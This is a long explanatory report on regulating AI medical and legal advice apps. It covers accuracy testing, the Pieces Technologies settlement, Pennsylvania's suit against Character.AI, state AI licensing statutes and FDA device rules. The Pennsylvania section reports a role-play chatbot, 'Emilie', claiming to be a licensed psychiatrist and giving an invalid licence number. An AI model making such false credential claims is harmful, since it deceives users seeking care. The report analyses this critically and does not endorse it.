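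An accuracy claim needs to include both the share of cancers the app catches and the share of harmless lesions it clears, because an app that flags everything never misses a cancer. Two of the apps caught all 20 melanomas in the study but correctly cleared only about 14% of the other lesions, so most users with a harmless mole would get a warning.

No dermatologist assessed those photographs, so the study cannot show whether any app is as accurate as one. Testing the claim "as accurate as a dermatologist" requires dermatologists to judge the same moles. They should also examine the patients in person, because in a clinic they can magnify a mole, feel it and compare it with the rest of the patient's skin. A comparison using only phone photographs could show only that the app is as accurate as a dermatologist looking at a phone photograph.

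The moles in a validation study should resemble those that users will photograph. In the ten-app study, every lesion was already due for biopsy, clinic staff took the pictures, and only four patients had skin in the two darkest categories of the usual six-point scale. App users take their own pictures, often in bad light, and most of their moles are harmless. But a representative sample would contain very few melanomas. If one photograph in 500 showed a melanoma, researchers would need 150,000 photographs to get 300 melanomas. A practical trial would include extra melanomas to measure sensitivity and use ordinary moles to measure false alarms.

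The trial also needs a reference diagnosis independent of both the app and the dermatologists it is compared with. For suspicious lesions, this is a biopsy. Doctors will not cut out thousands of harmless-looking moles for a study, so researchers would have to follow the patients who have them to see whether any develop cancer. Dolphin and Knowles measured agreement with other dermatologists, which is easier to obtain, but an app scores higher on that measure when it repeats those dermatologists' mistakes.

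No trial can prove that two accuracy rates are exactly equal. Researchers instead choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would still count as "as accurate", and test whether the data rule out a larger one. They call this a non-inferiority trial. For two separate groups of melanomas, one judged by the app and one by dermatologists, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

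where p is the share that both are expected to catch and d is the margin. The 6.2 comes from accepting a 5% risk of passing an app that falls short by the full margin, and wanting an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. If dermatologists catch 90% of melanomas and the margin is five percentage points, each group needs about 450. Halving the margin quadruples the number. (The trial can usually manage with fewer if the app and the dermatologists judge the same melanomas.) The researchers must fix the margin in advance, since anyone who has seen the results can choose one that the app meets.

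A passing result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and interface that was tested, so the app maker should repeat the test when any of them changes. Repeating it costs much less than the first trial because the photographs already have diagnoses. At the $0.0045 per case that Dolphin and Knowles paid, running 900 photographs through a new model would cost about $4. A change to the interface would require new tests with users.

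The mole app's maker has done none of this. Andrei and colleagues got poor results from three general models, which makes the maker's claim doubtful but doesn't disprove it, because the app may use a different model and certainly has its own instructions. The maker could test the app on photographs with known diagnoses in an afternoon, and would probably learn whether a full trial was worth paying for.

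Legal and financial advice often can't be checked against a definitive result, the way a diagnosis can be checked against a biopsy. A filing deadline or a tax bill has a right answer, but whether to settle a lawsuit is often a matter of judgment, and a test would need experienced lawyers to grade answers without knowing who wrote them. An investment app's good returns over a year may only reflect a rising market. The right answers can also change while the model stays the same, for example when a legislature amends a statute, so these apps need retesting on a schedule as well.

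### Rare errors and Pieces Technologies

Some companies advertise that serious errors almost never happen. Proving this takes far more checking than most people would guess.

Suppose a reviewer checks n randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

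| Outputs checked, with no errors | Error rate that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The same reasoning applies to the two apps that caught all 20 melanomas. The approximation is slightly too high for such a small sample, but the exact bound is still 14%, so an app with a perfect score might miss one melanoma in seven.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries for hospital staff of patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by the AI. To support that figure by direct checking, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without finding a severe error. If they found one, they would need to read about 474,000 in total. At two minutes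 each, 300,000 summaries would take 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person.

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had plenty to check. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system selected random summaries, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed those. This saves a great deal of work, but the physician never sees an error that the second AI misses. If the second AI missed half of the errors, the true error rate would be twice the measured rate. Physicians would also have to read a sample of the unflagged summaries to estimate how many it missed.

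An earlier announcement by Pieces Technologies (2023) gave a hallucination rate of "<.001", without a percent sign. Read literally, this means less than 1 in 1,000, which a test of 3,000 summaries with no hallucinations could support. With a percent sign, it would mean less than 1 in 100,000. Across 5.4 million summaries, the first rate would allow up to 5,400 hallucinations and the second up to 54.

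In a September 2024 press release, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces and called it the first of its kind (Texas Attorney General, 2024). His office had concluded that the company's advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said the press release misrepresented the settlement, and no court ruled on the dispute.

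The settlement imposed no financial penalty. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it. It must also warn current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, inform its directors and employees of the order, and submit to monitoring. The terms last five years, though Pieces may ask to end them after one year.

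Pieces pointed out that the industry has no standard way of classifying hallucinations by risk. That is a fair reason for inventing its own, but it also makes its reported rate of severe hallucinations harder to trust, because a company that defines "severe" narrowly enough can report almost any rate it likes. The duty to publish the definition therefore matters as much to a hospital as the number of summaries checked.

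### Cheaper evidence for small apps

A full trial could easily cost more than a small app will ever earn. Mole Detective's US sales, for example, would have paid for little of a trial that needed hundreds of melanomas, dermatologists' time and patient follow-up. If only large companies can afford to prove their claims, people who can't get an appointment with a dermatologist may go without tools that would have helped them. These losses are easy to overlook because they don't lead to lawsuits.

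This is a stronger argument against requiring trials for every app than against requiring them for every bold claim. Advertising law lets a company sell an untested app if it describes the app honestly, although an app that counts as a medical device may need evidence before it goes on sale. An app can also be useful without matching a dermatologist. Its maker could test whether users spot more dangerous moles with the app than by checking their skin without it. That claim is more modest, and more relevant to people who would not otherwise see a doctor.

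Testing with ordinary people need not be expensive. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford study received about £2,900 in total, though this excludes the cost of running the study and the time of the doctors who wrote the scenarios. Bean and colleagues propose starting with invented scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only if a model does well, so a bad app would fail early and at little expense. Expert review costs more. In the Fitbit study, clinicians spent over 250 hours evaluating 517 conversations.

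Testing with simulated patients costs even less. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) combined invented personas with Japanese symptom descriptions and had a commercial general model choose one of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. The audit tested 24 combinations at each of three levels of urgency and found that the model persistently underrated warning signs of serious illness. An app maker could run a similar test before launch and would have good reason to delay if the app failed. Passing would only weakly support an accuracy claim, because Oxford's simulated patients did much better than real ones.

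A small supervised pilot comes closer to real use. Google tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for preset safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and by the 3/n rule, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. Google could truthfully advertise what happened with those 98 patients, but not that the chatbot is as safe as a doctor.

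The FTC weighs the cost of evidence alongside the harm a false claim could do, so a small budget is a better excuse for limited evidence from a recipe app than from a melanoma app. The melanoma app's maker could still advertise a small test honestly by stating how many biopsied moles the test included, how many cancers the app missed and how many harmless moles it flagged.

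## Licensing law and apps that present themselves as professionals

An app maker that tests its product and reports the results honestly can still break licensing law, because a high accuracy score does not give software a state licence to diagnose patients or advise legal clients. A chatbot's false claim to hold a licence is usually much easier to prove than unlicensed practice.

### Practising and holding out

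Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it an offence for anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to practise, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in some other way. Holding forth, which lawyers also call holding out, means presenting oneself to the public as qualified. An unlicensed person who paints "MD" on an office door has held forth even if they have not yet seen a patient.

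To prove that an app practised medicine, a licensing board has to show where information ended and diagnosis began. Books and websites may describe the symptoms of depression to anyone, but telling a particular person that they have depression looks much more like a doctor's work. A chatbot can move from one to the other within a paragraph, and its maker will argue that it only gave information. The board may also have to persuade a court that a company can practise medicine through text that none of its employees wrote or read.

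A false claim to a licence is simpler to prove. The claim appears in the advertisement or the transcript, and the board can check a licence number against its own register. The board doesn't have to show that the advice was wrong or that the chatbot gave any, and under the Pennsylvania Act it doesn't have to show that anyone was injured.

States protect titles because patients can seldom judge a doctor's competence for themselves. An analysis of the California Legislature's bill *AB 489* (2025) describes title protection as reserving certain words for people who have met requirements that demonstrate competence. Patients can therefore take the title as a sign that someone has checked the holder's competence, and a chatbot that uses it gives them the same assurance without having met those requirements.

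### Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie"

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration said it was the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a US governor. The state had already set up a 12-member task force on AI and unlicensed practice, along with a form, a hotline and an email address for reporting bots.

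The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he picked "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with this character about 45,500 times by April 17.

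The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it said it technically could, because this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

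The state's single claim, under the Medical Practice Act, rests almost entirely on holding forth as a psychiatrist. The state contends that using the title and supplying a false licence number are each unauthorised practice. It does not argue that the character gave bad advice, and the complaint describes no completed assessment that could be checked.

The department is asking for a court order to stop the conduct and is not seeking money. If the court finds a violation, the Act requires it to issue an injunction that lasts until the offender obtains a licence, which for a chatbot company presumably means permanently. The Act leaves other civil and criminal penalties available. The state also announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

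Character.AI would not discuss the suit but told the Associated Press that it warns users that characters are not real people, that everything a character says "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on one for professional advice (Levy 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*). A company spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that these disclaimers appear in every chat and that users create the characters for entertainment and role play (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*).

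This is a better defence than the mole app's disclaimer about medical advice, because this disclaimer matches the product. An actor who plays a surgeon on television is not claiming to be a surgeon. Someone who chooses to play a doctor character's patient on a role-playing site has arguably agreed to a similar pretence. The investigator's questions also invited the false claims, since a model told to play a psychiatrist will tend to stay in character.

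But a television surgeon does not discuss viewers' own symptoms with them, or give a licence number when a worried viewer asks if he is real. A user who was unsure whether the chat was still fiction would ask about a licence to find out. The provisions that the state relies on contain no exception for warnings, and a court could decide that the claim alone violates them. It would help to know how many of the people behind those 45,500 interactions believed they were talking to a psychiatrist, but neither the complaint nor the company's public statements give a figure.

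If disclaimers don't protect Character.AI, similar ones are unlikely to protect the five other sites where White got false licence numbers.

### Responsibility for bots that users write

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI on the theory that the company practises medicine by "allowing" a character to talk to the public while posing as a doctor. Users have created more than 18 million characters, according to the complaint. A user typically writes a character's name, description and personality, and Character.AI supplies the model that generates the conversation. The company's relationship to a character's creator is therefore much like a model company's relationship to an app maker.

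The parallel is limited because Character.AI runs the site where the public finds the character. It displays the description, returns it in search results and sells a $9.99 monthly subscription for priority access. A company that rents its model to the mole app does none of this and may never see the app's advertisement. A ruling for Pennsylvania would therefore be a strong precedent against businesses that host other people's bots, including model companies that run their own galleries of customised chatbots, but a much weaker one against a company that only supplies the model.

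Liability may also depend on whether a user or the model wrote the words at issue. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If a user wrote "Doctor of psychiatry", Character.AI could argue that the law protects it from a claim based on that description. That argument is harder to make for the licence number, which the company's own model generated. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers model-generated text, but the argument is weakest for details that no user asked the model to invent.

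An app maker would find it even harder to blame someone else. If it tells a rented model to play a doctor and never admit to being an AI, it has come close to telling the model to claim a false credential.

### The case after the bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. A bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against the company, but an exception lets governments enforce public safety or regulatory law as long as they are not collecting a debt. Pennsylvania's request for an injunction appears to fit this exception, but officials cannot assume that it applies. Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* describes a bankruptcy judge scolding New Jersey's attorney general for assuming that her suit against an alleged seller of gun kits was immune from the freeze. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no reported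 ruling in the Pennsylvania case or order pausing it.

The states have meanwhile tried to get a similar result through the sale of the company. On October 14, a coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet. One was the removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Before the company filed for bankruptcy, the states had been negotiating with it over these and other problems but had not reached an agreement. Their notice cited the Pennsylvania suit, but it was not a formal objection to a sale. In November, Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reported that the draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions.

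Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will keep the service running and is committed to maintaining its safety standards. The announcement does not mention characters that pose as professionals. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8 on the sale, which the company expected to complete around the end of the month.

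If the sale goes through, Pennsylvania could end up with an injunction against a company that no longer runs Character.AI. The new owner would also have to obey the Medical Practice Act, but the state might need to add that company to the case or sue again.

### Statutes written for AI

Pennsylvania is applying a law written for human impostors to apps, while California has amended its rules to avoid relying on such a law. California's title laws had explicitly covered only the misrepresentation of individuals or corporations as medical providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). AB 489 became law in October 2025.

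The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets the state enforce its existing bans on protected healthcare titles against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title. It also prohibits an AI system from using words that imply a licensed human is providing the advice. Both rules apply to "advertising or functionality", so they cover a chatbot's answers as well as its store listing. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and a licensing board can ask a court for an injunction.

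A product called "AI Dermatologist" probably doesn't break the rule against implying that a licensed human is providing the advice, because buyers can see from the name that they are not dealing with a human. It may still break the older title laws, which prohibit terms that imply a licence. An app that answers "yes" when a user asks whether it is a real doctor would be much harder to defend under either rule.

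The phrase "develops or deploys" could also expose model companies to liability. It clearly covers an app maker that builds and sells an AI doctor. The company that trained the underlying model has also developed an AI system, but it can argue that the app, not the model, "uses" the title. The statute does not settle this question. It also has no exception for apps with disclaimers.

Other states have concentrated on mental health. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws differ in what they prohibit. Illinois's HB 1806 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. A licensed therapist there may use AI for administrative tasks but may not let it conduct therapy. Nevada's AB 406 mainly restricts claims, including claims that an AI system can provide professional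 mental healthcare or is a therapist. Under Tennessee's narrower SB 1580, a developer or deployer that presents an AI system as a qualified mental health professional commits a deceptive trade practice.

New York's S7263A would apply beyond healthcare. As introduced, the bill covered law as well as medicine, and it made a chatbot's operator liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that would be unauthorised practice if a person gave it. It exempted developers that only license their technology to the operator, so it would have applied to the app maker but not the model company. On May 26, 2026, the state Senate passed an amended version that removed users' right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general. The bill was waiting for the Assembly when Dechert, a law firm, described it.

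| Law | Who is bound | What it prohibits | Penalty | Effect of a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Protected healthcare titles, and words implying a licensed human | Injunctions and existing penalties; each use counts separately | No exception |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Any person or company offering therapy | Therapy not conducted by a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation | No exception |
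| Nevada AB 406 | Companies that provide AI systems | Claims that AI is a therapist or provides professional mental healthcare | Up to $15,000 per violation | No exception |
| New York S7263A (bill) | Chatbot operators | Advice reserved for licensed professionals | Up to $15,000 per day | Telling users that the chatbot is not human is no defence |

An app maker could comply with California's law by calling its product a "skin checker" and instructing the model to deny being a doctor, while still selling the same verdicts. Illinois's law doesn't allow this for therapy, because it applies to any chatbot that conducts therapy, whatever the product is called. But it does allow self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, so makers of "wellness companions" can describe their products as self-help. Regulators will then have to decide when support becomes treatment.

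The mole app's slogan does not claim a licence, so it probably doesn't break a title law on its own. The system prompt is the larger risk. If it leads the app to tell a Californian that she is talking to a real doctor, the app's maker violates AB 489 each time. The maker could easily add an instruction to deny holding a licence, but would need to check that the model follows it. A board could also argue that "looks benign" is a diagnosis and that the app is practising medicine, whatever the maker calls it. That would be harder to prove, but changing the prompt would not protect the maker from it.

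### Software that gives legal advice

Licensing rules for lawyers follow the same pattern. State courts and bar associations generally let anyone publish information about the law but allow only lawyers to apply it to a particular person's situation. For example, a website can explain how eviction works, but telling a tenant which defence to raise is closer to practising law.

Courts were applying this distinction to software well before general models existed. In 1999, a federal judge in Texas ruled that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked users questions and produced documents such as wills, was practising law. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the statute's definition to exclude software that carries a clear and conspicuous statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court threw out the ruling. Texas thus lets a disclaimer decide the matter,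 the opposite of New York's approach. The exception was written for document software, however, and may not protect a chatbot that discusses strategy with its user.

A federal appeals court was stricter in 2007, when it applied California law to a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The program decided which property a debtor should claim as exempt from creditors, and its seller advertised it as an expert system that knew the law. The court held that the seller had practised law without a licence. It looked at what the program did, but the advertising helped show that customers were buying legal judgment rather than just typing. Advertising an app as an "AI attorney" similarly provides evidence of what the product is for. The State Bar of California took a similar position against DoNotPay.

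Nippon Life, an insurer, is testing the rule against a general chatbot. In a suit filed in federal court in Illinois in 2026, it accuses OpenAI of unauthorised practice of law because ChatGPT allegedly helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim that she had already settled. The resulting legal filings were directed at the insurer. Nippon Life cannot point to a false licence number like Emilie's, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a lawyer, so the insurer has to argue that the conversations themselves were legal practice. The court may also have to consider whether a private company can enforce a rule that the courts and the bar normally enforce. The Florida man who is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice makes the equivalent claim about practising medicine.

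If that theory succeeds, it would affect model companies much more than the title laws do. A company can train its model not to claim a licence, but it can't easily stop the model from applying law to facts without making it useless for a large share of ordinary questions.

### The free speech objection

Advice is speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. *Upsolve v. James* is the clearest test of whether this protects people who give legal advice without a licence. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection suits and help them fill in a simple form that the state provides. This would have been unauthorised practice of law under New York's rules, so Upsolve and a Bronx pastor sued the attorney general, Letitia James.

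A federal judge sided with them in 2022, reasoning that the state was restricting speech because of its content. Such restrictions trigger strict scrutiny, a test that governments rarely pass. In 2025 the Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision. It agreed that the rules restricted speech but considered them content-neutral, because they depend on whether the speaker has a licence, not on the message. The state therefore faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to show that its rules serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back for the judge to apply that test.

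Other appeals courts have ruled inconsistently. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for a retired Texas vet who had emailed advice about animals he had never examined. It treated the advice as speech and found the state's justification inadequate. The Third Circuit upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a local licence before seeing patients there by video. It reasoned that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and doesn't trigger strict scrutiny, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. That ruling helps Pennsylvania, which is in the Third Circuit, against Character.AI, although the state's own courts are not bound by the federal court's reasoning.

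All of those disputes involved human speakers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The company and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so the court will not make a final ruling on the question. Even if the output itself is not protected, users may have a right to receive information, and people write the app maker's instructions and advertisements.

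The First Amendment objection is weak against laws that ban misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution does not protect. A state can therefore stop an app maker from selling a chatbot as a licensed psychiatrist. Character.AI has a stronger argument, because it can describe a character's claims as fiction rather than a sales pitch. The objection is strongest against laws that restrict the advice itself, such as Illinois's therapy law or New York's bill. A court that followed the Fifth Circuit would want evidence that the advice does harm and that a warning or a quality requirement would not be enough.

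### People who cannot afford a professional

Licensing makes professional help safer but also scarcer and more expensive. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without a chatbot, a tenant in that position would usually use a search engine, ask a relative or miss the hearing. A decision to ban the chatbot should therefore depend on how it compares with those alternatives rather than with a lawyer.

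Professions also have an interest in keeping work for their own members. The California Medical Association and SEIU California, a union with many healthcare members, were the source of AB 489, according to a later California Legislature analysis of the bill. Their involvement is a reason to ask whom a rule protects, particularly if it restricts useful work as well as false titles. It doesn't make the bill a bad idea, and the Assembly passed it 79–0.

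Defenders of licensing reply that people with little money are also the least able to recover from bad advice. Someone who misses a filing deadline because of a chatbot can lose a home, while a wealthier user could have paid a lawyer to check. Defenders can also cite the Oxford study, in which chatbots did not help people choose the right medical action. A cheap product doesn't improve access if it is no better than free alternatives. But better instructions made Google's symptom checker much more accurate, so a ban based on the poor results of a plain chat window could remove tools that work.

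The objection that regulation reduces access to advice has very little force against title laws, which bar apps from claiming to be licensed professionals. A chatbot's false claim to have passed the bar exam doesn't give anyone more legal help, and people who can't get a second opinion have the most to lose from believing it. The objection is stronger against bans on giving advice, and a state that adopts one ought to show that its residents are better off with no advice than with a chatbot's.

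Regulators have options between banning these apps and leaving them unregulated. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a programme in which approved businesses can offer legal services that would otherwise be unauthorised practice, as long as they report data that can reveal harm to customers. An app maker in such a programme has to show how well its product works for its users, which a licence to practise law was not designed to measure.

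## When advertising turns an app into a medical device or an investment adviser

A state can relax its own licensing rules for an app maker, but it cannot exempt the company from federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can consist entirely of software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies that sell investment advice. An app maker can come under either agency's authority because of how it advertises, and can sometimes avoid that by making vaguer claims.

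### How the FDA decides what an app is for

Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intention from the product's design, distribution, website and advertising, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis of Pennsylvania's Character.AI suit. In 1992 a federal court applied this principle to surgeons' gloves and ruled that a manufacturer cannot avoid regulation merely by saying it did not intend to sell a device. A disclaimer therefore doesn't change a product's status, and Cooley warns that regulators may use the disclaimer as evidence that the company knew the law.

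The same software can be a device under one advertisement and not under another. Imagine a chatbot that asks about sleep, work and exercise and then suggests a daily routine. If its maker advertises it for managing stress, it is not a device. If the maker advertises the same chatbot as a treatment for an anxiety disorder, it is. (EU law also starts from the purpose a maker gives its product.)

The maker of a medical device usually needs FDA review before selling it, though some low-risk devices are exempt. For many moderate-risk devices, the maker must file a "510(k)" notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. A device with no such predecessor generally needs a fuller application. The maker must also investigate complaints and report serious injuries.

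### The wellness exemption

In 2016 Congress excluded software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), in effect since January 6, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. Acceptable subjects include fitness, sleep, stress, weight and self-esteem.

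An app maker may also mention a disease, but only to claim that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" it, and only if medical opinion generally accepts the link. One of the FDA's examples is an app that reminds people to stay out of direct sun when ultraviolet levels are high, which may help reduce the risk of skin cancer. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that software that makes no reference to disease falls outside the definition of a device, but for software that links a healthy lifestyle to a disease, the FDA only promises not to enforce the rules. The FDA could withdraw that promise without a new law.

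According to the FDA, a product that estimates readings such as blood pressure loses the exemption if it claims "clinical equivalence" or "clinical accuracy", refers to diagnostic thresholds, or shows prompts that recommend specific medical action. The rule covers the product's interface and functions as well as its advertising. The product may suggest that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

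The product must also be low-risk, but the FDA's questions about risk mostly concern physical hazards, such as needles, implants and lasers. The agency accepts that a fitness tracker may be inaccurate, as long as the maker makes no claims about disease. It also warns that a product covered by the policy may not have been shown to be safe or effective, so a wellness app may be as untested as the mole app.

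### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, tested the limits of the exemption with Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave users daily blood pressure estimates based on their heart rate and blood flow during sleep. In July 2025 the FDA sent the company a warning letter, a formal notice that it considers a product unlawful. The agency reasoned that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025). It also cited the company's marketing to support its case, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025).

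Six months later, the FDA changed its position. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, the agency's 2025 statements suggested that no blood pressure monitor could be a wellness product, but the January guidance allows one to be if its maker intends it only for wellness. The guidance requires blood pressure values to be validated. WHOOP changed the feature and its labelling, and in June 2026 the FDA closed the case, citing both those changes and the new guidance in its closing letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026).

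WHOOP's case shows that whether a product counts as a medical device can depend heavily on how it is described, but also on how the FDA interprets the law. Congress had not changed the definition of a device between the two letters. An app maker that relies on the FDA's current tolerance could face a stricter reading under a later commissioner.

### Why the exemption for doctors' tools does not cover patients

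Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on January 29, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
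3. It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets that professional review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a patient's asthma diagnosis and age from the record and gives a doctor a list of approved treatments can qualify for the statute's exemption from the definition of a device. The doctor knows the alternatives, can examine the patient and can reject the list. A patient usually can't do any of this, so showing the reasons for an answer does much less to prevent a mistake. The exemption mentions only professionals, and the FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

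The January revisions loosened the exemption for doctors' tools but did not extend it to apps for patients. Software may now give a doctor a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, and the FDA will not enforce the device rules if the other conditions are met. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made these changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The commissioner at the time presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the documents barely mention AI.

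An app that counts as a device doesn't always need FDA permission, however. Under a separate policy on software, the agency has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some simple patient tools, such as those that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and suggest when to see a doctor. The maker of a text-based symptom checker could argue that its chatbot belongs in this group. That argument gets weaker as the chatbot moves from listing possibilities to telling a user what is wrong.

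The mole app is an easy case, because the FDA's own examples of a device include software that analyses an image of a skin lesion to identify whether it is malignant or benign. The agency treats a photograph as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the person took it for another reason. The exemption would not cover the app even if it were sold only to dermatologists, because it would still analyse an image. Its maker therefore appears to be selling an unauthorised device.

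### Warning letters to AI companies

The FDA has enforced these rules against a few AI apps. In February 2025 it sent a warning letter to Exer Labs, whose website advertised an app to "screen and treat Parkinson's, TB, Cerebral Palsy and more." According to Citeline's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter*, these claims went far beyond what the FDA had allowed. The company had to change its marketing or stop distributing the product until it had approval.

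The FDA's warning letter *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (August 2025) shows in more detail how the agency uses a company's own words as evidence. SeniorLife had registered its app as equipment for measuring exercise. But its website offered a five-minute eye-movement test for early signs of Alzheimer's disease and "a quick pre-diagnosis" by AI. The FDA quoted eight passages from the website to show that the company intended the app for diagnosis. It also objected to the words "FDA Approved" in the app's store listings, because it had not approved the app.

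The letter does not allege that SeniorLife's tests gave wrong results. As with an unsubstantiated advertisement, the agency could act without finding an injured user or measuring the app's accuracy. It inspected the company and found that SeniorLife had no procedures for handling complaints, auditing quality or training staff. The agency gave the company 15 business days to respond and warned of possible seizure, court orders and fines.

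Exer Labs, SeniorLife and WHOOP all sold products that measured the body, not chatbots that act as doctors. Cooley says the FDA has taken little action against chatbot companies because of timing and limited resources, not because it lacks the power, and notes that state attorneys general have led enforcement so far.

The FDA issues few warning letters for an industry of this size. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) counted 14 letters about medical devices of all kinds that the agency issued in the first quarter of 2026 and had posted by mid-May. Covington's later *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) found no new letters about device advertising from two of the FDA's main device offices. As with the FTC, the maker of a small app has little reason to expect a public case.

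### Who would have to test a device built on a rented model

The existing guidance barely covers apps whose makers rent their model from another company. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) summarises the difficulty for app makers, who may not know how the model company trained or tested a model, or when the company will update it.

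One approach in the paper, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not just the underlying model. This fits the evidence that a model's exam scores are a poor measure of the app built around it.

The paper also discusses letting a model company file information about its model with the FDA, which could help app makers that lack access to that information. But according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a filing would not authorise any medical use, and the app maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

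None of this is binding yet. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the document as 26 questions and no policy changes. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies had sent the agency hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Utah's supervised prescribing pilot

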